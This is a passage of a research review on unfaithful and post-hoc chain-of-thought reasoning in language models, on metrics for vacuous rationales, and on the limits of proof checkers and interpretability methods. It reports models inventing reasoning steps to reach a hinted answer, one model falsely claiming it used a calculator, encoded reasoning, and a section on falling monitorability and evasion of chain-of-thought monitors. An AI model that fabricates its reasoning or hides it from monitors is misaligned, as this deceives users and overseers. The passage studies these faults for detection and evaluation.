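A rationale that omits the hint is incomplete, but a model can also invent a step to reach the hinted answer. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when given a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint. Suppose the last steps of such a problem are to multiply a cosine by 5 and round down, and the user suggests that the answer is 4. A model could divide 4 by 5, write that the cosine is 0.8, and then appear to calculate 5 × 0.8 = 4. The written working would appear to derive the answer from the cosine, when the model had actually derived the cosine from the suggested answer.

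The attribution graph, which traces how features inside the model affect one another, revealed this kind of backward reasoning in Haiku. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news article about the research, reports that when Haiku got the same problem without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

A cosine value chosen to produce 4 can't support the claim that the answer is 4, so this is a restating derivation. Anyone could find the error by calculating the cosine, without looking inside the model, but only the graph could show where the number came from.

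### Reading the answer before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models have an answer ready without being given a hint. They gave five models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion weights four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to spot anachronisms, check conclusions about the order of objects, judge whether actions were socially acceptable, and judge whether statements about sport were plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon.

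Their probe was the average activation before a final answer of yes, minus the average before a final answer of no:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, the researchers measured how closely the activation pointed in the direction w. The table gives the probe's area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also shows how often the models changed a correct answer when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or a misleading version. Each range covers the five models.

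| Task | Probe AUC | Changed without reasoning (%) | Changed after misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social judgements | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

Probes worked best on the tasks where written reasoning improved accuracy least. They worked worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. On anachronisms, models rarely needed their reasoning but often changed a correct answer when the reasoning supported a different one. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning the model can still change them.

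A high probe AUC doesn't prove that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. On the sport questions, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.956, yet removing the reasoning changed 52 per cent of the model's answers.

Next, the researchers tried to change the answers by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative α towards no. For comparison, the researchers added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. They plotted the results for each model and task but gave no overall rate. Steering with w changed answers more often than the random vectors did in every case, especially in the largest model of each family. The random vectors also changed many answers, and the rate levelled off at about 50 per cent, as one would expect from a model reduced to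 guessing.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the written reasoning often went wrong in one of two ways. Sometimes the model invented a false premise that supported the new answer. The researchers call this confabulation. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

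GPT-5-mini classified these responses. In a random sample of 200, it found 47 with false premises but a conclusion that followed from them, and 40 with true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 108 had both faults, which became more common as the steering grew stronger. It labelled the other five sound, but those labels must have been mistakes because all the answers were wrong. When it classified the sample again, it gave 81.5 per cent of the responses the same label.

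The confabulations suggest that steering changed more than the last word, since the model also produced premises to match. The conclusions that didn't follow from the written reasoning are less informative, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer and may simply have pushed that word towards yes or no. They say they can't tell whether the steering changed an early decision or acted later.

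The results may not apply to models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms. Steering had almost no effect, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models settle more of their answers while writing, but they tested only one such model.

### How strongly the model holds its first answer

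A model may have a first answer without being sure of it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated how sure models were by recording the probability P_i they gave each option in a multiple-choice question before any reasoning. From these they calculated the entropy, scaled by the number of options n:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \log P_i$$

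H is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it gives every option the same probability, so a low value means a strong initial belief.

For a question Q, a rationale R and an answer A, the probability of producing both the rationale and the answer is

$$P(A,R\mid Q) = P(R\mid Q)\,P(A\mid Q,R)$$

An initial belief can change which rationale the model writes and how much that rationale influences the answer.

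Wan and colleagues found that when Mistral-7B had a strong initial belief about a common-sense question, it wrote shorter rationales, with more about its chosen answer and less about why the alternatives were wrong. These rationales also supported its first answer more often. The researchers compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. Some of this could instead be because easy questions need less discussion.

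To study the second factor, the researchers gave each model rationales that another model had written in support of a different answer. On common-sense questions, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral-7B's rationales 50 per cent of the time when its initial belief was strong and 78 per cent when it was weak. With the roles reversed, the figures were 51 and 83 per cent. Some of the rationales may have supported wrong answers, so ignoring them wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the strength of a model's initial belief clearly affected whether it followed a contrary rationale.

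Researchers sometimes count answers that stay the same with and without reasoning as a sign of unfaithfulness, but this count doesn't show how often a model ignores the conclusion of its own reasoning. Wan and colleagues found unchanged answers mostly when the model's initial beliefs were strong, whereas answers that disagreed with the model's own rationale were more common when those beliefs were weak.

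### Telling the faults apart

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes post-hoc reasoning from two other faults. In *encoded reasoning*, the model relies on its written steps but writes them in a code that readers can't understand. In *internalised reasoning*, it works out the answer in its activations while writing something that doesn't express that work.

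To detect these faults, they change the chain of thought and measure how the probability of the model's original answer shifts from p to p′. Two of their three scores have the form

$$\frac{\log p - \log p'}{-(\log p + \log p')}$$

To measure *necessity*, the researchers remove the chain of thought, tell the model not to reason, and apply this formula. For *substantivity*, they apply it after replacing the chain of thought with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem. For *paraphrasability*, they reword the chain of thought without changing its meaning and reverse the formula's sign, so a negative score means the rewording made the answer less likely. They expected the following patterns.

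| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |

They tested the scores by fine-tuning copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to show each fault on three kinds of puzzle. The post-hoc copy learned to write reasoning for an answer already given in the prompt. The encoded copy learned to reason with a fixed set of substitute words, and the internalised copy learned to write about a different puzzle before giving the right answer. As training progressed, each score detected the fault it was meant to. But the signals developed at different speeds, and on one puzzle the sign of encoded reasoning was strongest early in training and then faded.

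This test made post-hoc reasoning easy to detect. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the prompt still contained the correct answer, so the model could copy it. Post-hoc reasoning might be harder to detect in a model that had settled on an answer by itself.

The formula also exaggerates small changes in probability when the model is nearly certain of an answer. Necessity is 0.83 if removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 99 to 90 per cent, but only 0.33 if it lowers it from 50 to 25 per cent. A high score can therefore come from reasoning that has little effect on the answer's probability.

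Such faults matter to developers who monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models in its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. However, OpenAI says its evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed them to do so.

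### Knowing the answer first

A model may settle on an answer early and still give a sound derivation of it, just as a teacher who already knows that 17 × 6 = 102 can write out a correct calculation for a pupil. When the model reached the answer doesn't affect whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows.

A written explanation can be faithful even if the model had the answer before writing it. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Texas and then Austin before it wrote its next word. If it had then explained that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, the explanation would still have described part of the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the model's representation of Texas and checking whether the answer changes.

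A probe may also detect the reason for an answer rather than the answer itself. One of Cox and colleagues' questions describes a man speaking into an iPhone during the battle of Iwo Jima. If the model represents the phone as an anachronism before it starts writing, a probe could predict its answer from that alone. Written reasoning that then cites the anachronism could still give the model's real reason for the answer.

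Written reasoning can also serve as a check on a first answer. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80 per cent of the time. When the answer is wrong, writing out the reasoning leads the model to change it in 40 per cent of cases, and when it is right, in 2 per cent. The probability that an answer is right, given that the model kept it, is then

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.98}{0.8\times 0.98 + 0.2\times 0.6} \approx 0.87$$

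If the model always keeps its first answer and finds arguments to support it, the figure stays at 80 per cent. Those arguments would then give a reader no more reason to trust the answer unless the reader could check them.

A reader can check each line of a mathematical proof, so it doesn't matter whether the author knew the result in advance. Whether a model settled on its answer first matters more when it compares the lengths of two obscure books and cites page counts that the reader can't easily look up. The page counts are evidence for the answer if the model recalled them without regard to it, but not if it chose them to fit. An easy way to look for the difference is to swap the two books in the question and ask again, because page counts chosen to fit an answer may change.

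## Detecting rationales and proofs that restate their conclusion

A model asked where to keep personal mushrooms fresh might answer "refrigerator" and explain that personal mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator. The explanation is true and agrees with the answer, but it is a vacuous rationale because it only combines the question and the answer. Anyone who doubted the answer would doubt the explanation for the same reason.

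A common way of scoring rationales gives this one full marks. Researchers train an evaluator, a separate model that tries to predict the answer, and measure how much the rationale helps it:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy with question and rationale} - \text{accuracy with question alone}$$

Suppose the evaluator gets 60 per cent of answers right from the questions alone. Rationales that repeat the answer can raise this to 100 per cent, for the highest possible score of 40 points. A rationale saying that mushrooms spoil more slowly in the cold might not be enough for the evaluator to choose between "refrigerator" and "cellar". It would then score lower than a rationale that repeats the answer, even though it gives a reason and the repetition doesn't.

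Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, measured this effect with T5, an older language model. They sorted human-written rationales by whether they revealed the answer and whether they added background knowledge. They trained one copy of T5 with rationales for 5 per cent of its training questions and another with none, then gave both copies rationales in the test. When the rationales only revealed the answer, the copy trained with rationales got 89.0 per cent of questions right and the other got 46.8. When the rationales added background without revealing the answer, the copies got 59.9 and 40.7 per cent respectively, though this group contained only 59 questions. The copy trained without rationales did better when given the questions alone, scoring 57.0 per cent over the whole test, so rationales seem to lower the accuracy of a model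 that hasn't trained with them.

### What people write when asked for reasons

The rationales came from CoS-E and ECQA, two collections that cover the same multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Researchers had paid people to write a reason for each correct answer, and the instructions for ECQA were much stricter. On 120 questions, Sun and colleagues asked annotators to compare the two. The annotators found background knowledge in 85.8 per cent of the ECQA rationales and 30.0 per cent of the CoS-E ones. (These figures are from the paper's results. Its abstract and introduction give other percentages, which also disagree with each other.)

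One of the researchers then classified 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand and found that 88.45 per cent added no background. One person had explained why somebody might like a large house by writing "This word is most relevant". The researcher judged the rationales more harshly than the annotators had, probably because they used different samples and standards. The annotators also agreed with one another only moderately. By either assessment, most CoS-E rationales are poor examples of how to justify an answer, and developers have used them to train models to generate explanations.

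A good rationale can reveal the answer, since an explanation usually states what it explains. The annotators said that 83.3 per cent of the ECQA rationales revealed the answer, and most of those must also have contained useful background. A detector that rejected every rationale containing the answer would therefore reject many good ones.

A rationale can also reveal the answer through the order of its sentences. Every ECQA rationale discusses the correct option first and then the wrong ones. After training with a small share of these rationales, T5 got 93.9 per cent of test questions right with the sentences in their original order, but 76.7 per cent after the researchers shuffled them. It had evidently learned to rely on what came first.

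### Measuring what a rationale adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with a vacuous one instead of with the bare question. A program first turns the question x and the answer y into a single sentence b, such as the one about mushrooms. One evaluator, g′, predicts the answer from b alone. Another, g, predicts it from b together with the real rationale r. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that they give to the answer:

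$$\text{REV}(x,y,r) = \log_2 g[r,b](y) - \log_2 g'[b](y)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. If the answer has a probability of 0.80 given the vacuous sentence alone and 0.96 once the rationale is added, the score is log₂(0.96/0.80), or about 0.26 bits. If the probability stays at 0.80, the rationale adds nothing and scores 0. If it falls to 0.40, the score is −1 bit, because the rationale points towards a different answer.

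Two older accuracy-based measures gave vacuous rationales high scores on ECQA, while REV gave them low scores. The table shows average REV scores for four datasets. The model-written rationales came from versions of T5.

| Collection | Human-written | Model, given the correct answer | Model, answer then rationale | Model, rationale then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
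| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The low scores for CoS-E agree with Sun and colleagues' findings. On 230 ECQA questions, people judged how much each rationale added, and their judgments put the four sources in the same order as REV.

The scores for e-SNLI are harder to interpret. The task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to rationales that only fill in a template such as "A implies B". But the scores may also be low because their vacuous sentences already reveal the answer. One reads "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", where "indicates" means almost the same as the label "entailment". If the answer already has a probability of 0.95 given such a sentence, even a perfect rationale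 can add only log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits.

REV also doesn't check whether a rationale is true or its answer correct. Chen and colleagues applied it to chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59 per cent, but their average REV scores were close, at 0.92 and 0.99. Each model's scores were also similar for right and wrong answers, because its rationales added information that supported whichever answer it gave.

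### Removing the words that give the answer away

The problem with the baseline is worse for yes-or-no questions, because "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" reveals whether the label is true or false. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) therefore drops the vacuous sentence and tries to make the evaluator ignore any words that leak the answer. The method has three steps.

1. They train a very simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone. Such a model can't follow an argument, so the words that most affect its predictions are probably leaks.
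2. Another model rewrites those words once for every possible answer, leaving the correct label unchanged. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False" in one copy, although the label is still "true".
3. They train the evaluator on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in some copies and not in others.

In simplified form, the evaluator Φ minimises

$$\sum_{e}\left[L_e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_e(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

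Here L_e is the evaluator's error on the copies edited to suggest answer e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w scales all of the evaluator's outputs up or down, which makes the evaluator more or less confident. If the evaluator relied on "The answer is True", more confidence would reduce its error on the copies where those words matched the label, and less confidence would reduce its error where they didn't. Both derivatives would then be far from zero, and the penalty would be large. An evaluator that relied on facts common to all the copies could avoid the penalty.

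The final score is the log-probability of the answer given the question and the rationale, minus the answer's log-probability given the question alone. Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions with relevant facts written by people. Scores in the table are comparable only within a column.

| Rationale | RORA | REV | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.138 |
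| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.406 |
| Vacuous sentence | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.376 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.406 |

RORA scored the facts almost the same with and without the answer attached, and scored the two empty rationales much lower. REV and the gain in accuracy both scored a bare statement of the answer higher than the facts. Without the three steps, the same formula gave the bare answer 0.673 and the facts 0.121, so the improvement came from the steps.

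REV did better on ECQA, where each question has its own set of options and a sentence containing the answer doesn't show which word is the answer. But REV's evaluator isn't given the original question, so a "rationale" that only repeated the ECQA question scored 0.436, higher than any REV score in either of the researchers' main comparisons. Presumably the evaluator could compare the question with the combined sentence and identify the word that had been added.

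RORA has limits too. On ECQA, it scored vacuous sentences at 0.325, well below the 1.30 for human-written rationales but well above the 0.025 for the bare answer. Its scores for individual StrategyQA rationales correlated at only 0.36 with human judgements, although REV's correlated at 0.05. Users also have to choose how readily to treat a word as a leak and how strong to make the penalty. In one test, when the penalty weight λ rose above about 100, the evaluator began to ignore useful information as well, and scores fell towards zero.

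Like REV, RORA doesn't check facts. One StrategyQA question asks whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, baseball teams in Los Angeles and Chicago. Jiang and colleagues print a model-written rationale that gives the wall's length as 1,948 km, names the teams' cities and concludes "yes". This does more than restate the answer, but it is unsound because the cities are about 2,800 km apart, farther than a wall of that length could reach. The correct answer is still "yes", because the real wall is far longer.

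### Reasons written for a known answer

Both methods predate today's reasoning models. More recent work has examined a practice that can produce restatement on a large scale. Developers often have questions with good answers but no reasoning connecting them. They can give a model both the question and the answer, ask it to write the steps in between, and then train a second model, the student, on the result. This reasoning is deliberately post-hoc, written from an answer the student won't have when it has to reason for itself.

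Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, propose three measures of how much such reasoning depends on the answer. The simplest is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning, leaving out words from the question and giving more weight to rare ones. The second measures how much seeing the answer A reduces the model's uncertainty about each token of the reasoning R:

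$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(\,\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\,\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\Big]$$

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, Q is the question, R_{<t} is the reasoning so far and T is its length. The last measure is the share of the model's initial uncertainty about the answer that the reasoning removes:

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A\mid Q,R) - \ell(A\mid Q)}{-\,\ell(A\mid Q)}$$

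Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. If adding the reasoning to the model's input raises ℓ from −2 to −0.5, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

REV would score a similar rise as a merit, whereas Peng and colleagues treat a very high value as a sign that the reasoning encodes the answer. Either interpretation can be right, because an excellent derivation and a sentence that states the answer both make the answer easy to predict. Interpreting the value therefore requires a comparison, such as with REV's vacuous sentence or with the scores of reasoning written without seeing the answer.

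Peng and colleagues tested three remedies. The first tells the model not to reveal the answer until the end, and the second is a more forceful version of that instruction. In the third, their own method, the model first writes an outline of labelled steps without values, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then writes the reasoning from the outline. The table gives rescaled scores, where higher means more dependence on the answer.

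| Instruction | Shared words | Effect on each token | Answer recoverable from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Forceful version | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased the answer's effect on each token. Peng and colleagues compare this to being told not to think of a white bear, which makes people think of one. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

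The difference in entropy may have a simpler explanation. Once the reasoning has stated the answer, showing the model the answer separately adds little information, so the difference shrinks. Reasoning that hides the answer keeps the difference large for longer, even if the model isn't monitoring anything. The evidence from other models is also mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rated how answer-driven 500 examples looked. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the hidden-answer reasoning very slightly worse than the ordinary kind, and GPT-5.4 rated it slightly better. Both preferred the outline method, especially when the reasoning came from a model fine-tuned to use it.

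Training on ordinary answer-first reasoning seems to harm performance. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, scored 70.0 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition before this training and 33.3 per cent after. With the best version of the outline method, it scored 44.2 per cent. However, the training data contained little comparable mathematics, and the comparison included no model trained on reasoning written without the answer, so it can't show how much of the drop came from seeing the answer first.

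Giving a model the answer doesn't always make its rationale worse. In the REV experiments, rationales that T5 wrote when given the correct answer scored nearly as well as human ones on ECQA, and people rated them above those it wrote without the answer. Part of that advantage must come from T5 not having to justify wrong answers.

### Circular steps in longer solutions

In a solution of a dozen steps, only one or two may be restatements. Developers use *process reward models*, which grade each step of a solution, to choose between solutions and to train other models. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these models, and general language models given the same task, find eight types of fault. GPT-4o inserted the faults into correct solutions to mathematics problems, producing 6,051 faulty test cases, 758 of them for "circular logic".

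They use "circular logic" to mean reasoning that goes from A to C, back to A, and then to B, when it could have gone directly from A to B. For example, a solution might say that n is a multiple of 4, so n = 4k for some whole number k, so n is a multiple of 4, so n is even. If the problem states that n is a multiple of 4, this detour is harmless because the conclusion still rests on something given.

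The graders' scores combine accuracy on good steps with accuracy on bad ones, and random guessing scores about 50 overall. On circular logic, people scored 81.7. The best model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 with reasoning, scored 63.8, and the best purpose-built grader scored 62.8. Several scored below 50. Some graders approved nearly everything. Across the benchmark, for example, ReasonEval-7B correctly judged 95.5 per cent of good steps but only 21.2 per cent of bad ones. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

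Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, found a similar weakness with a test built from school mathematics problems. They inserted steps that were true but made no progress, such as exact repeats and circular restatements, and recorded the percentage of steps each grader kept. The last column covers the human-written steps in the solutions with circular insertions.

| Grader | Exact repeats | Circular steps | Original steps |
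|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval 7B | 65.6 | 48.1 | 97.5 |
| ReasonEval 34B | 77.8 | 37.6 | 93.5 |
| ThinkPRM 1.5B | 62.6 | 71.8 | 78.1 |
| ThinkPRM 7B | 68.5 | 76.2 | 88.8 |
| ThinkPRM 14B | 85.8 | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 96.8 | 86.1 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 83.7 | 87.0 | 95.5 |
| Lee and Yu's own measure | 0.0 | 1.9 | 48.0 |

Five of the seven existing graders kept between 72 and 91 per cent of the circular steps, and ThinkPRM 14B kept them almost as often as the original steps. Most of these graders learned to recognise correct steps, and a step that repeats a true statement is still correct, so keeping it isn't exactly an error. But this means a high grade doesn't show that a step contributed anything.

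Lee and Yu's measure compares each step with the previous one and with the question. It also estimates how much information the step contains for its length and how much it changes the meaning of the text so far. It catches nearly all the circular steps but fully keeps only about half of the original steps. Lee and Yu reply that it marks nearly all the rest for merging with a neighbour, not for deletion, and that human solutions are often wordy.

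They tested this by shortening solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had written, removing the final answers and asking the model to complete the solutions. Accuracy fell only from 82.0 to 81.1 per cent with 31 per cent fewer tokens. Deleting half the steps at random saved about as many tokens but reduced accuracy to 66.7 per cent. So the measure was good at finding text the model could do without. But that text may still have had an effect when the model first wrote it, and a human reader might find it helpful.

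### Circular arguments and repeating loops

A circular argument in the traditional sense is a more serious fault than a detour. Suppose a model has to prove that a whole number n is even. It writes that n is even because n² is even, and that n² is even because n is even. Both inferences are valid, so a grader that checks one line at a time could pass both. Together they give no reason to believe that n is even, because each claim relies only on the other.

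To catch this, a checker has to record what each claim depends on and trace those dependencies back from the conclusion. Every path should end at something given or already proved, but here the path leads back to the conclusion. Comparing the wording of claims won't reliably reveal the circularity, since a model could restate the same claim in quite different words, for instance by saying that n leaves no remainder when divided by 2.

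A model stuck in a loop has a different problem. It repeats a sentence or paragraph, perhaps "Let me check that once more", until it reaches its length limit. This can happen because a phrase that has already appeared several times can become the most probable continuation. The fault is in how the model generates text, and the repeated paragraph might contain a sound proof. Developers can often stop the repetition by lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but that wouldn't give the proof about n any support.

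### What a proof assistant guarantees

The strictest way to check a mathematical derivation is with a *proof assistant*, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the user writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed logical rules from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A proof can't use the theorem it is meant to prove, or a later theorem that depends on it, as a premise. Lean would therefore reject the two claims about n and n², because the proof of whichever came first would rely on the other.

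If Lean's kernel works correctly, a proof that it accepts contains no invalid step, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem relies on, and that list will include the placeholder.

A proof checker such as Lean guarantees that the formal statement has been proved, but that statement may not express what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Somebody who wanted to show that a company never makes a loss could write its income and costs as natural numbers and prove that income minus costs is never negative. Lean would accept the proof, but it would hold even for a company that loses money, because the subtraction turns every loss into 0. Similarly, any statement about all objects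 that meet contradictory conditions is true, because no such objects exist.

A proof assistant accepts a valid proof even if an assumption already contains the result. "If P, then P" is a valid theorem for any statement P. The repetition is obvious in that form but can be hard to see inside a definition. For example, the Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and a famous question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. Suppose somebody defines a "regular flow" as a solution with several technical properties, one of which is that it stays smooth for all time. The theorem "every regular flow stays smooth" then has a one-line proof. Lean's list of the axioms used in a proof would include the result if the author had added it as an axiom, but it doesn't show assumptions that are part of a definition.

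A proof can assume something unproved and still be useful, as long as the stated result includes the assumption. For example, mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Anyone who wants the conclusion of such a theorem on its own still needs independent support for the condition, which the proof assistant can't supply.

People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on, but not the proof. They can test a definition by checking that familiar examples satisfy it and familiar non-examples don't. They can also try to prove in Lean that at least one object meets all of a theorem's conditions, which would show that the conditions don't contradict each other. For the regular flows, a reader would need to ask what somebody must know about a flow before calling it regular.

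These checks now matter for a large body of work. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its claim about the Navier–Stokes equations a month earlier. Many include Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. It also reported that OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

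Mathematicians have to check a manuscript without a Lean proof line by line, including for circular arguments like the one about n. If there is a Lean proof, the kernel checks the steps, but mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the manuscript announces. That may be quick for a statement about whole numbers, but the Hodge conjecture depends on a long chain of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could make the formal version easier than the real problem. If a model wrote both the manuscript and the formal statement, both may contain the same misreading of the problem, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is right. Even at one hour per manuscript, checking 722 of them would take one person about 90 eight-hour days.

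## When an interpretability method supplies the result it reports

Researchers' explanations of models can also be as empty as a rationale that restates its answer. Suppose a method indicates that a network works out the state before it names the capital. If the method would give the same result for a network that doesn't do this, the result is no evidence for the claim. The risk is greatest when researchers fit something to the network, such as a probe or a set of features, because the fitted part may perform the computation that they attribute to the network.

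### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm with part of the network's internal state. Under that matching, the network implements the algorithm if changing those parts changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

To test this, they run the network on one input, called the base, and replace a matched state with its value from a run on another input, called the source. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. The share of swaps where the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA).

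Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, then checks whether both are true.

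Suppose researchers match V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. They take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the first variable. The algorithm now has two true values and outputs "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The network's output differs from the algorithm's on two of the 32 possible swaps of a single variable, which gives an IIA of about 94 per cent.

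The matching is wrong here because each of the network's two numbers mixes both inputs. Rotating (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂. If researchers swap these values instead and then undo the rotation, the network gives the same output as the algorithm every time.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a large network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find one by gradient descent. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's prediction. The researchers are therefore training the map to produce the result they want to test for. Measuring the IIA on swaps left out of training gives some protection, as does restricting the map to a rotation, which can do little except choose which directions to swap.

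A perfect score can be misleading even with a rotation. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. An algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", had an IIA of 100 per cent. But the matched state turned out to hold the two words separately, not the relation between them.

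### Any algorithm that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complex. They proved that, under five assumptions, researchers can then match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves the task.

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as strings of text do.
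2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most large networks come close to meeting the first four. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if the arithmetic is exact. The third could fail for models with very large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

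A hypothetical network shows why the theorem is plausible. The network has stored "Austin" as the answer for Dallas and "Sacramento" as the answer for Oakland, as separate facts, and it never identifies a state. Its activations differ for the two cities, so a complex enough map can label one set "Texas" and the other "California". When a researcher changes the label from Texas to California, the map has to convert the new label back into activations, and it can return ones that lead to "Sacramento". The network then gives the answer that the two-step algorithm predicts, but the information about which city is in which state came from the map.

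The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, but experiments by Sutter and colleagues showed a similar problem with them. In one example sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm first finds the order of the names and then picks one. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, in versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. When the map was a small reversible neural network, the IIA was 100 per cent at every model size even when the weights were random, although such models can't do the task.

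They also used a task from earlier work by Geiger and colleagues, in which a small network receives two pairs of items and outputs "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. With the most complex map, the IIA was above 80 per cent before the network was trained, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

In the trained version of that network, rotations gave much lower scores in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the intermediate comparisons were easier to find in the earlier layers. With the complex map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so that apparent finding also disappeared.

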